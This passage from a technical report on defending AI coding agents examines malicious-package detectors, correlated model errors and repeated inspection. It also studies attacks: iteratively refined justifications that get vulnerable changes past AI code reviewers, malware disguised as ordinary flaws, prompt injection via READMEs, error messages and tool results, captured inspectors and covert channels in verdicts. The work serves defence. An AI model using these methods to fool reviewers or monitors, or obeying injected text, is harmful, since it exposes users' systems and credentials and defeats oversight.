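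Adding a second tool can also make results worse. Adding Packj's static variant to GuardDog in this way caught 665 more malicious packages but raised 6,015 more false alarms, which cut precision from 97 to 50 percent. Combining two SAP variants that use the same 140 measurements brought no gain, because they missed almost the same packages. A second tool is useful only if it catches malicious packages the first one misses without adding many false alarms.

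An operator can instead require both tools to agree. With GuardDog and IntelGuard, this raised precision to 99.5 percent and lowered recall to 86.3 percent. GuardDog took 2.55 seconds per package and SocketAI took 146, so Guo and colleagues suggest screening everything with a fast tool and sending only what it flags to a language model. Malware that the fast tool misses would then never reach the model.

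### Language models as reviewers

In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with five styles of prompt. The models missed few malicious packages but raised many false alarms. In about half of the configurations, most of the packages the model flagged were harmless. The average F1 score ranged from 0.40 for a small open model to 0.99 for GPT-4.1. These scores are based on only 10 malicious and 93 benign packages, so a single miss lowers recall by ten percentage points. The benign packages were also unusually short, at no more than 260 lines. The finding that models tend to over-report is probably more reliable than the ranking of the models.

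In a larger test on 370 malicious packages, the models had to identify which of 47 signs of malice each package showed, and they found only 41 percent of the signs present. They missed 29 percent of the shell commands, which are visible in the code, and 75 percent of the cases of typosquatting, where a package imitates the name of a popular one. To recognise typosquatting, a model has to know which package names are popular, and the code doesn't contain that information. An inspector could supply it. Until that happens, a model's explanation of what a package does deserves less trust than its verdict on whether the package is malicious.

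Obfuscation, which makes code hard to read without changing what it does, can lead a model to flag harmless code as malicious. In *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, GPT-4.1 alone classified 96.7 percent of unobfuscated Python packages correctly. When Guo and colleagues obfuscated both malicious and harmless packages, its accuracy fell to 68.6 percent. It still caught almost 99 percent of the malicious packages but also flagged 637 of the 1,019 harmless ones, apparently because it treated obfuscation itself as a sign of malice. Their system, PyGuard, gives the model patterns of behaviour learned from the mistakes of older tools, and it flagged only 25 of the same harmless packages.

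Very large files can be impossible for a language model to analyse, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. One package compromised in the Miasma campaign hid its payload in a 4.5-megabyte file, inside a list of more than 1.3 million numbers. Scanners often skip such files. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) tested several scanners on 512 large npm files, of which 166 were malicious. Depending on the model and the method, the scanners could analyse only 69 to 86 percent of the files. With skipped files counted as benign, as they would be in practice, the scanners missed 28 to 40 percent of the malicious files.

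The CASHEWS program shortens a file before the model reads it. It decodes disguised code, separates out bundled libraries, removes parts that seem unrelated to sensitive operations, and abbreviates long names and strings. If the file is still too long, the model gets only the three most suspicious parts. With these steps, the scanners could analyse nearly every file, and they missed 16 to 22 percent of the malicious ones.

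Shortening a file can also remove the malicious code, which in some cases was in the part that CASHEWS had ranked fourth. On the full collection of 4,884 files, most of them small, preprocessing raised one scanner's miss rate from 9.5 to 13.2 percent, so Noirot Ferrand and colleagues recommend it mainly for large files. A gate can also block any file the inspector was unable to read, though this option suits a registry less well. Blocking keeps unread files from getting through, but it also rejects some harmless packages, since developers routinely bundle many libraries into one huge file.

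*CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) combines reading code with running it. One language model plans the investigation and gives tasks to two others. One of these decodes suspicious code, running fragments in a sandbox where necessary, and the other looks up web addresses and downloads whatever the package would have fetched. On 500 malicious and 2,500 benign Python packages, the system detected 98.4 percent of the malicious ones on the first attempt and raised two false alarms, both because it misclassified an insecure programming habit as malicious. The median analysis took four and a half minutes.

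Among the Python studies, this is the best result on realistic benign packages, which Toda and Mori drew at random from new PyPI uploads. GuardDog raised 206 false alarms on the same packages. However, CHASE reads only the files that run on installation or import. According to earlier research that Toda and Mori cite, about 12 percent of malicious packages have their payload in other files. CHASE would miss the instrument package if its upload function were in a file that loads only when somebody opens a reading.

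### Why most alarms can be false

Almost half of the packages in the npm comparison were malicious. In a real registry, only a tiny fraction are, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose 100 of 100,000 new releases are malicious, and an inspector has a recall of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 2 percent, meaning that it flags 2 percent of harmless releases. Then:

- it catches 0.95 × 100 = 95 malicious releases;
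- it flags 0.02 × 99,900 = 1,998 harmless ones;
- its precision is 95 / (95 + 1,998), or about 4.5 percent.

On a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless packages, the same inspector would have a precision of 98 percent. In general, if a share b of all releases is malicious, recall is R and the false-positive rate is F, then

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F).

When b is very small, precision depends mostly on how F compares with b. In this example, the inspector would need a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent for half of its alarms to be correct.

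IntelGuard flagged 108 of the 7,288 benign npm packages, or 1.5 percent. If it performed equally well on the 100,000 releases, its precision would be about 6 percent instead of 98 percent. Requiring GuardDog and IntelGuard to agree would raise precision to about 18 percent. CHASE's false-alarm rate of 0.08 percent would give a precision of 55 percent, but two false alarms are too few to estimate that rate reliably. The true rate could well be 0.3 percent, in which case three out of four alarms would be false.

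Measurements on live registries are roughly in line with this arithmetic. Montaruli and colleagues ran their classifier on 91,949 releases that appeared on PyPI over 37 days in 2025. They knew of 216 malicious ones, a share more than twice as high as in the example. The results depended heavily on where they set the threshold:

| False-positive rate | Recall | Precision | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
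| 10% | 90.7% | 2.1% | 9,152 |
| 1% | 83.3% | 18.7% | 781 |
| 0.1% | 42.6% | 53.2% | 81 |

At the strictest setting, about half of the classifier's alarms were correct, but it missed more than half of the known malware. Its true recall may be lower, because this figure excludes malicious packages that nobody has found. An earlier version caught 95 percent of the malware in a standard test set at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, but only about 69 percent of the malware in a live stream from PyPI.

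Other tools have also produced many false alarms. Montaruli and colleagues cite a ten-day trial on PyPI and npm in which an earlier detector had a precision of 4.4 percent, almost exactly the figure in the example. PyPI introduced a malware scanner in 2020 and abandoned it two years later because of false alarms. Its maintainers have about 20 minutes a week to check alarms.

PyGuard's live results look far better. Over three months it flagged 233 of 8,249 new PyPI packages, and PyPI confirmed 219 of them as malicious, a precision of at least 94 percent. Malware was much more common in this sample, at almost 3 percent, perhaps because it contained only new packages rather than updates to old ones. Guo and colleagues date the trial to spring 2024, a year before the release of GPT-4.1, the model in their main tests. The live system must therefore have differed from the one they tested in the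 laboratory.

An agent's gate handles far fewer packages than a registry does. In a second trial, Montaruli and colleagues monitored 584 packages that a large software company relied on. The loose setting that had produced over 9,000 false alarms on PyPI produced 46 in 37 days. No attack on these packages occurred in that time, so the trial shows that the number of false alarms is manageable, but not how many attacks the setting would catch.

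An inspector can also be useful despite low precision. In the example, only 5 of the 97,907 releases that pass are malicious, so the gate reduces the risk from one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000. A false alarm does little harm if the agent can choose a different package. If the blocked package is the only one that reads the instrument's format, the agent will probably have to ask the user. About 21 of every 22 such alarms would be false, so the user may soon stop checking them.

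## Whether inspecting code repeatedly makes it safer

In the proposed defence, sandboxed inspectors examine incoming code repeatedly. Running the same inspector several times can correct its random slips. Using different inspectors may reveal things that the original always overlooks, and examining the code again weeks later can draw on information that was not available earlier.

### The arithmetic of repeated passes

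Suppose an inspector misses 10 percent of malicious packages, and the gate blocks a package if any pass raises an alarm. If the passes are independent, so that a miss on one pass makes a miss on the next no more likely, the share of malicious packages that gets past all five passes is

0.1<sup>5</sup> = 0.00001,

or 0.001 percent. The gate would admit one malicious package in 100,000.

Now suppose that 5 percent of payloads are invisible to the inspector however often it looks, while a single pass still misses 10 percent overall. If q is the chance of missing a visible payload, then 0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10, so q is about 0.053. The share missed after k passes is

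0.05 + 0.95q<sup>k</sup>.

The chance that all five passes miss is still about 5 percent, which is 5,000 times what it would be if the passes were independent. An operator who tests the inspector with one pass per package cannot tell whether repeated passes are independent, because the miss rate for a single pass is 10 percent either way.

Repetition also adds false alarms. If each pass independently flags 2 percent of harmless packages, five passes will flag about 9.6 percent of them at least once (1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>).

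| Passes | Malware missed, all passes independent | Malware missed, 5% invisible | Harmless packages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% | 3.96% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% | 5.88% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% | 9.61% |

In the earlier example, 100 of 100,000 new releases are malicious. If 5 percent of payloads are invisible, a second pass catches about five more malicious releases and adds almost 2,000 false alarms. The third, fourth and fifth passes together add over 5,600 false alarms and will probably catch no more malicious releases.

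The gate could instead block a package only if at least three of five passes flag it. If the passes are independent, this cuts false alarms to less than 0.01 percent and misses 0.9 percent of malware, or 5.1 percent if some payloads are invisible. Majority voting is therefore a good way to remove random false alarms, but it does not remove systematic ones. A model that treats all obfuscated code as suspicious, as GPT-4.1 did in the study of Python packages, will probably flag a harmless obfuscated package on most passes.

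Payloads do not have to be completely invisible for the independent figure to be too optimistic. Let m be the chance that one pass misses a particular payload, and let E stand for the average over all payloads. The share missed after k passes is E[m<sup>k</sup>], and

E[m<sup>k</sup>] ≥ (E[m])<sup>k</sup>.

The two sides are equal only if every payload is equally hard to detect. Otherwise the early passes catch the easy payloads and the hard ones remain.

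### Running the same inspector again

An inspector that applies fixed rules returns the same result each time it checks the same code, so repeating the inspection changes neither the miss rate nor the number of false alarms. Test runs in a sandbox can vary slightly more, but if a payload waits for an instrument file, five runs without that file will not trigger it. Each run also gives hostile code another chance to attack the inspector's sandbox.

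Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so their answers vary, and a second reading may catch a line that the first one missed. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured how much verdicts change in automated code review, where a language model examines changes that outsiders propose to a software project. Each change in their experiment reintroduced a known security flaw by undoing its fix. Claude Code had correctly rejected 16 of these changes, and a commercial service called CodeRabbit had correctly rejected 13. The researchers had the same reviewer examine each rejected change ten more times.

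Claude Code accepted a change in 4 percent of these reviews and CodeRabbit in 8 percent. Only two of Claude Code's 16 changes and two of CodeRabbit's 13 passed at least once. If the acceptances had been spread at random, about six and eight would have. The reviewers' mistakes were concentrated on a few changes, as they would be if some changes are much harder to judge than others.

The effect of repeated inspection also depends on how the gate handles conflicting verdicts. More passes make the gate stricter if any rejection blocks the code, but weaker if an agent can resubmit a rejected package until some pass accepts it. The gate therefore has to record rejections.

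### Whether different inspectors make different mistakes

If two inspectors miss shares m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> of all payloads, the share that both miss is

m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub> + c,

where the covariance c measures how far the two find the same payloads difficult. Independent inspectors have a covariance of zero. If they struggle with the same payloads, c is positive. It can also be negative, when one inspector is good at exactly what the other is bad at, and the pair then does better than two independent inspectors would.

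Software engineers faced this question long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority answer. The method's promised reliability depends on the programs failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption directly. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases, and then all of them ran on the same million random inputs.

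Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9 percent of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had examined by then all appeared in programs from both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake.

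Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper rejected the assumption of independent failures for this one program only, and it did not conclude that N-version programming never works.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the trial cases. At least two of these programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the agent system often made no difference, as 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake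 was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. One very poor program produced more than half of all the single-program failures, and two better programs could outvote it. But voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups failed 419 times.

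Language models also tend to make the same mistakes when they answer questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Better models may therefore miss fewer payloads, but a larger share of the payloads one model misses may also be missed by another.

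Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Kohli converts the overlap into an effective number of independent judges,

n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ),

where n is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With n = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time and the best single judge 71.8 percent. The overlap may be smaller on questions with clearer answers, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree and counted the most common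 human answer as correct.

For a gate that blocks code on any alarm, the important number is how often all the inspectors are wrong at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this rate for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could be from 3 to 8 percent. On programming tasks that Chen graded by running the code, the rate was 7.9 percent. No method of choosing among the models' answers can solve these problems, because none of the answers is right. Chen also proves that this rate cannot be calculated from how often pairs of models fail together. A standard statistical estimate from the pairs predicted 2.1 percent for the mathematics problems, less than half the measured rate.

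An operator therefore has to run all the inspectors on the same known malware and count the samples that all of them miss. Even this count is probably too low, because a payload that has evaded every inspector in the world is still undiscovered and will not be in the test set.

Studies of security review are more encouraging about combining models than studies of mathematics problems are. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026), a study at Airbnb, tested models on flaws that the company had found and fixed in its own software. GPT-5.5 found the most flaws when reviewing the change that had introduced each one (57 percent of 40), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the most when searching the whole codebase (69 percent of 49). One model family was better at working out how an attacker could use a suspicious piece of code, while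 the other read more files and found problems that the first missed.

*MOSAIC-Bench* (2026) reports an even clearer difference in what reviewers catch, based on 199 chains of code changes that introduce vulnerabilities. OpenAI's Codex models caught data leaks through the way a program packages its output but missed weak settings for login cookies. Anthropic's models did the reverse. A pair with one reviewer from each company caught all 199. The pair was tested on the same chains that revealed these blind spots, so it would probably catch a smaller share of new cases. A third reviewer, Google's Gemini, rejected so many changes that it might also raise more false alarms on harmless code.

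These results fit the npm study, where a second tool helped only if it caught packages that the first missed. A second model from another company is worth trying, but its value has to be measured on malicious code. The evidence gives little reason to expect much from a fifth or ninth model.

### Attackers who rehearse against the inspector

All these averages cover payloads, questions or flaws that nobody chose for their ability to defeat the inspectors. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and can revise an attack until it passes, then submit only that version.

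Suppose the attacker can try many variants of a payload on a private copy of the gate. If each variant has a 0.001 percent chance of passing, as in the hopeful calculation, the attacker needs about 69,000 variants for an even chance that at least one passes. If each has a 5 percent chance, 14 variants are enough. An attacker who can read the inspector's objections and respond to them may need fewer.

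Alexopoulos and colleagues tested this kind of attacker in their main experiment, using 33 known vulnerabilities from 20 real projects. They ran everything on private copies, so no live project received a malicious change. When each change was described only by a neutral sentence, Claude Code rejected 16 of the 17 it reviewed and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16.

The researchers then tried ready-made misleading texts. Some said an expert had written the code, some said the code was correct, and others misstated its purpose. Across 264 combinations, these texts helped the attacker only once, and CodeRabbit rejected that change in all five repeat reviews. Sometimes they backfired. For example, Claude Code had accepted one change with the neutral sentence but rejected it when the text said the change added a protection that it actually removed.

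Attacks worked far better when a language model revised them to answer the reviewer's objections. The model wrote a persuasive justification for each vulnerable change and rewrote it if the reviewer rejected the change. The first version succeeded in 15 of 33 cases. After up to ten revisions, 32 of the 33 vulnerabilities had passed review, including all 17 sent to Claude Code, each within four revisions. Each attempt cost less than two dollars on average. In one case, the justification included a mathematical "proof" that the change could not expose any data, and the reviewer gave the change ten out of ten for security.

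The reviewer's feedback mattered more than the number of attempts. Alexopoulos and colleagues generated ten new justifications for each of 17 cases that had needed refinement, without using the reviewer's objections. Claude Code accepted 14 percent of these and CodeRabbit 4 percent. Keeping an inspector's details secret would therefore make an attack harder, though at least one of the ten attempts still succeeded in seven of the 17 cases.

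Running the reviewer again on the successful changes gave some protection. Claude Code accepted them again in 76 percent of repeat reviews and CodeRabbit in 66 percent, so one extra review would have caught about a quarter to a third of them. If every change had the same chance of passing, about 25 percent of those sent to Claude Code and 13 percent of those sent to CodeRabbit would survive five further reviews. If some changes were more likely to pass than others, these shares would be higher. An attacker who knew that the gate used five reviews could also keep refining a change until it passed all five. Attackers can rehearse against prompt injection defences in the same way.

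Removing the descriptive text was much more effective. Deleting only the description of the change let the reviewers catch half of the 32 attacks that had succeeded. When the researchers also removed the author's summary message and the comments in the code, the reviewers accepted only four changes, all of which they had also accepted with the neutral sentence. The attack had worked through the text rather than the code. In one case, CodeRabbit had searched for the name of a protective function and found it in a comment the attacker had planted.

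The attackers in this experiment refined their text against a reviewer that could read it, but they might also have had some success against a reviewer that saw only the code of incoming packages, for example by giving variables misleading names. Removing the text also removes useful evidence, because an inspector can hardly judge whether the instrument package works as described without reading the description. The agent could instead tell the inspector why it chose the package, which was to read a certain file format. The inspector could then compare the code with this purpose and ignore the author's description.

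### Malice disguised as carelessness

An attacker can also change the code itself so that inspectors notice the dangerous part but misjudge it. In *PhantomSkill*, Lin and Yu (2026) had a language model rewrite openly malicious scripts to look like honest programs with an ordinary security flaw. The attacker controls the input that triggers the flaw, so the script can still steal credentials or run commands. Lin and Yu hid these scripts in agent skills, which otherwise worked almost as well as before.

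The table shows how often each inspector recognised the scripts as malicious. The first four rows are for the coding agent Cursor with different models, and the rest are for security scanners.

| Inspector | Openly malicious scripts | Disguised scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor with Qwen3 | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Cursor with GLM-4.7 | 10.0% | 2.2% |
| Cursor with GPT-5.5 | 25.4% | 11.4% |
| Cursor with Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.3% | 90.0% |
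| Mondoo | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cisco, fixed rules | 24.0% | 17.1% |
| Cisco, language model | 100.0% | 76.3% |
| Snyk | 100.0% | 98.9% |

Cisco's fixed-rule scanner reported a vulnerability in every disguised script, and its language-model scanner did so in 98.9 percent, but they did not always classify the scripts as malware. If the gate blocks only malware, repeating such a scan helps little, because the scanner has already detected the dangerous code and misclassified it. Lin and Yu recommend treating an exploitable flaw in a skill as if it were malicious. This would have stopped nearly all the disguised scripts run through Cisco's scanners, but it would also block many honest authors who write insecure code.

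The choice of inspector made a larger difference than repetition could. Five passes with GPT-5.5, if independent, would together recognise about 45 percent of the disguised scripts, half as many as one pass with Claude Opus 4.7. However, Opus and Snyk achieved their strong results against an attacker who did not revise the scripts in response to their verdicts. The code review experiment suggests they would do worse against one who did.

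### A correct verdict at the wrong time

No inspector can correctly judge every program it is shown, but assuming one that can lets us separate errors of judgement from errors of timing. Such an inspector would still let harmful code through in three situations.

Code that passes inspection may later fetch code that nobody has inspected. Suppose the instrument package downloads a description of the file format each time it starts and runs whatever it receives. During the inspection, the package author's server sends something harmless, and the inspector correctly reports that nothing bad happened. A week later, the server sends malicious code. A stricter inspector could reject every package that runs downloaded code, but this would also block legitimate installers that download the parts they need.

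The code may change after approval. A plugin can update itself, and a package name can point to a newer release. Remote tool servers are particularly difficult because the user receives nothing new to inspect when the operator changes one. Anthropic continually reviews the servers in its own directory. It advises users to treat any other server as untrusted and to try it first on fake data in a contained environment, but such a trial shows only how the server behaves at the time.

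The code may also run before anyone checks it. Claude Code, for example, used to read project settings too early, and outside researchers reported three such flaws between mid-2025 and January 2026. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) lists two flaws of this kind from the US government's vulnerability database. One let project code run before the user accepted the trust prompt. The other let a malicious project send out data, including the user's Anthropic API keys, before the user confirmed trust. Anthropic fixed the first in version 1.0.111 and the second in version 2.0.65.

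Even a perfect inspector attached to the trust prompt would not have prevented the damage, which was done before the prompt appeared. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its configuration as suspiciously as a request from the internet. Under the proposed defence, therefore, no editor or agent should open a downloaded folder until the gate has admitted it.

All three situations involve a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, although in the third the use comes before the check. Rashidi surveyed 39 papers on the security of agents' execution environments and found the same weakness in permissions, files, web pages and tool servers. A system approves something once and then trusts it indefinitely, even though it can change.

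Agents create such gaps in ordinary work too. An agent may read a file, spend several steps on something else, and then act as if the file had not changed. According to Rashidi, *Mind the Gap* introduced TOCTOU-Bench, a set of 66 tasks, to measure this. The study combined three countermeasures: rewriting the prompts, monitoring whether files or other data had changed, and merging tools so that a check and the action that depends on it happen together. Flaws of this kind fell from 12 percent of the agents' runs to 8 percent, a useful reduction that still left two-thirds of them. Making changes impossible is more reliable, for example by having the agent use a read-only copy of what the inspector examined.

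### What pinning a version fixes

Pinning a package means recording the cryptographic hash of the approved version and refusing anything with a different hash. An attacker cannot feasibly produce a different file with the same hash, so the code that runs is the code the inspector examined. This defeats an attacker who takes over the author's account and replaces the file or publishes a new version under the same name. The operator also has to pin every package the approved one depends on, or the attacker can change one of those instead.

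Pinning keeps the code from changing, but the same code can behave differently on another date or machine, or when a server sends a different reply. The hash does not cover anything the program downloads while it runs. Cutting off the network while the package is in use prevents such downloads, if the task does not need a connection. A remote tool server cannot be pinned, because the user never has its code.

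Anthropic also points out that pinning, like checking signatures or reading the source, addresses the risk that a tool runs malicious code but not the risk of prompt injection in the material the tool brings in. An approved, unchanged GitHub connector can still deliver a web page or project description that a stranger has just written.

Pinning a hash also preserves mistakes. If the inspector wrongly approved a malicious version, every later installation gets that version. If the approved version has an accidental security flaw, the fix isn't installed until somebody approves a newer release.

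### When another look is worth having

Re-examining approved code makes most sense when there is new information. For example, a package may pass inspection hours before another user reports that it steals credentials. Running the same inspector again might produce the same wrong verdict, but comparing the package's hash with a list of known malware would identify it at once. An operator who records every approved hash and where it ran can check all past approvals this way within minutes. Rescanning old approvals is also useful when a tool gets new rules, since those rules may cover a previously unknown attack. Neither measure can undo a theft, but both can help the operator identify which machines to rebuild and which keys to replace.

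A waiting period lets some of this information arrive before the agent uses the code. A rule that new releases must be at least a day old would have kept out both the malicious versions of Nx and the tampered Claude Code extension, which were each available for less than half a day. But people discovered both of these attacks quickly. A payload that stays hidden for months will outlast any practical waiting period, and an attacker who expects a waiting period can program the payload to stay inactive until it ends.

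Waiting also helps only if somebody else examines the code in the meantime. A commercial scanner flagged the malicious Nx versions, but a user raised the alarm. If everyone waited a day, fewer users would run a new release early and notice a problem, so registries and security companies would have to find more of the malware themselves. Urgent security fixes need a faster route, such as an immediate inspection with stricter rules and approval by a person.

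Inspecting the same release several times on the same day is most useful when each inspection uses different evidence. If two inspections each cannot detect 5 percent of payloads, both will miss only 0.25 percent if their gaps are unrelated, but the full 5 percent if their gaps are identical. Two language models reading the same files are likely to have more similar gaps than a model and a test run.

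CodeRabbit caught only one of the vulnerabilities every time. The change that contained it called a function that executes text as code, and CodeRabbit flagged the call whatever the description said. Alexopoulos and colleagues attribute this to the service's simpler reasoning. A fixed rule has the same advantage because it flags a dangerous function regardless of any explanation.

An operator with time for five passes over the instrument package could make each one a different check. A language model could read the code with its comments and description removed. A second check could trace where the contents of an instrument file go, and a third could open an invented instrument file in a sandbox and record any connection. A fourth could cover the author's history and whether the package's name imitates a better-known one. For the fifth, the operator could wait a week and look for new reports.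 A payload that uploads the readings might get past any one of these checks, but to pass all five, the attacker would have to make the code look harmless, behave harmlessly with a realistic file, come from a plausible author and go unnoticed by everyone else who installed it.

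## Text that instructs the agent, and what an inspector may report back

The checks described so far mostly look for harmful code, but a package can also steer an agent with text that never runs as code. Suppose the instrument package's README, the file that explains how to use the package, contains an instruction to upload a sample reading to the author's website for calibration. An ordinary computer does nothing with this text, but an agent that reads it may carry out the upload.

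### Why the line between code and data fails

Ordinary software can keep code and data apart. Programmers once inserted users' input directly into commands written in the database language SQL, so an attacker could type part of a command and have the database run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by setting the structure of the command before the user's text is added. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain that this solution does not carry over to language models because natural language lacks the grammar that lets an SQL parser distinguish a command from a piece of text, and models learn to follow instructions wherever they appear.

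The model receives the user's request and the stranger's README as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. A developer can add a warning that the README is untrusted, but the warning is only more text in the same sequence, and the model may ignore it.

Error messages are particularly hard to screen. When the agent runs the instrument package, it may get a message that a component is missing, along with the command to install it. Legitimate programs often print such messages, and a useful agent acts on them. An attacker can print the same message with the name of a malicious component, and the wording won't reveal the attack.

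A trusted tool can also deliver text that instructs the agent. In Anthropic's example, a GitHub connector passes every malware check but still loads a README containing malicious instructions into the text the model reads. The attack is hard to find afterwards because the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore recommends scanning the results of such tools as strictly as web pages, before the model sees them. Scanning adds some delay and does not catch everything.

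Injected text can also outlast the task that brought it in. If it gets into an agent's memory or a project's instruction file, the agent reads it again at the start of every session. After the phishing exercise in which Claude sent out AWS credentials, Anthropic's staff shared the malicious prompt on the company's Slack. When somebody pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, the staff added a distinctive marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

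### Deceived and captured inspectors

An inspector has to read hostile material, so it is exposed to the same attacks as the agent. An inspector is deceived if it follows its own instructions but reaches the wrong verdict, for example because a comment describes an upload as a backup. Misleading descriptions have swayed automated code reviewers in this way. An inspector is captured if it follows the attacker's instructions instead, which lets the attacker choose the verdict and perhaps use the inspector for other things.

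One way to capture an inspector is through a bug in the software it uses to unpack archives and parse files, which may let a specially made file run commands. Any inspector has to do this unpacking and parsing, so fixed-rule scanners are as exposed to such bugs as language models. In the demonstration against Snyk's scanner, the scanner ran a command from the file it was examining without any persuasion.

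Coding agents have had similar flaws. Rashidi describes the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, where contestants had to exploit a coding agent in ordinary use through a web page, repository or media file they controlled. Merely persuading the agent's model to say something did not count. Contestants demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and a single flaw in how Codex processed its input earned $40,000. An inspector that opens the same files with similar software runs a similar risk.

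The other route is prompt injection, which works only on inspectors that use a language model. What the attacker gains depends on the model's tools. The attacker can run shell commands within the sandbox if the model can, but controls only the model's answer if it has no tools.

| Inspector | What the attacker controls | What an intact sandbox prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Deceived | One mistaken judgement | Nothing, because the inspector breaks no rule |
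| Captured through injected text | The model's answer and any tools it has | Access to files, credentials and connections that the policy forbids |
| Captured through a software bug | Potentially every program in the sandbox | The same |

In all three cases, the gate can receive a false verdict of "safe" even if the sandbox is intact, because the verdict is the one thing the sandbox has to let through.

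The operator should also build the gate on the assumption that the inspector can be captured. Any check on the verdict's format has to run outside the inspector's sandbox, since a payload in control of the inspector could skip a check inside it. The gate itself should record which package each verdict belongs to, or an inspector captured by one package could approve another. For the same reason, each package needs a fresh inspector. The gate should treat a missing or malformed verdict as a rejection, because otherwise an attacker could get a package through by crashing the inspector.

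### How much information a verdict can carry

As with any output, a choice among N possible verdicts conveys at most log<sub>2</sub> N bits, even if the attacker controls the inspector completely.

| Form of the verdict | Possible verdicts | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of eight labels | 8 | 3 bits |
| A score from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| A summary of 1,000 keyboard characters | 95<sup>1000</sup> | About 6,570 bits |

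With a yes-or-no verdict, the attacker can only make the gate admit the malicious package, though that may be all they want. If the inspector can return one of eight labels, the attacker can choose among eight responses that the operator wrote in advance, and the operator can decide whether the worst of them is acceptable.

No such list exists for free text. An instruction to install a second package takes about 40 characters, so a 1,000-character summary has room for it and for a plausible reason to obey. If the agent reads the summary, the attacker has a new way to instruct it, even though the inspector's sandbox worked as intended.

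Even a few bits per verdict add up over many packages, which is another reason to keep secrets out of the inspector and start it afresh each time. The timing of a verdict can also be a covert channel, unless the gate releases verdicts on a fixed schedule.

Even adding the name of the most suspicious file to the verdict can widen the channel considerably, because the package's author chose that name. The inspector could instead report the file's position in a list that the gate made earlier. For a package with 200 files, this takes less than eight bits, and the gate can look up the name for a person who needs it. A longer explanation can go to a person instead of the agent, but people can be misled, and the Slack episode shows how easily text meant for people can reach an agent.

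Based on similar reasoning, FIDES, the system presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, can optionally let a yes-or-no value or a choice from a short list past a policy check because the value's possible influence is small. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) object in *The LLMbda Calculus* that nobody can tell from a single run whether such a value was a harmless exception or a leak. Their objection is a good reason to permit the exception only at places the operator has reviewed, such as the gate.

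Limiting the inspector to a narrow verdict also leaves the agent exposed to text it reads for itself. After the gate admits the instrument package, the agent has to learn how to use it, so it reads the README, the function names and any error messages, all of which come from the package's author.

A sub-agent, a second agent that works for the main one, could read the documentation and report the relevant facts. Anthropic sees value in this if the sub-agent returns structured facts instead of raw text. But it warns that if the main agent trusts the report more than the original document because it came from its own sub-agent, an attacker can exploit that trust. Instructions injected into the document would then carry more authority coming through a compromised sub-agent than if the main agent had read them directly. The main agent should therefore trust a free-text summary of an untrusted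 document no more than the document itself.

### Separating the model that acts from the model that reads

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never reads outside text. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them. If the user asks for a summary of the package's README, the steps are:

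1. The privileged model asks for the README. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name $VAR1 and tells the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1.
3. The controller gives the README to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

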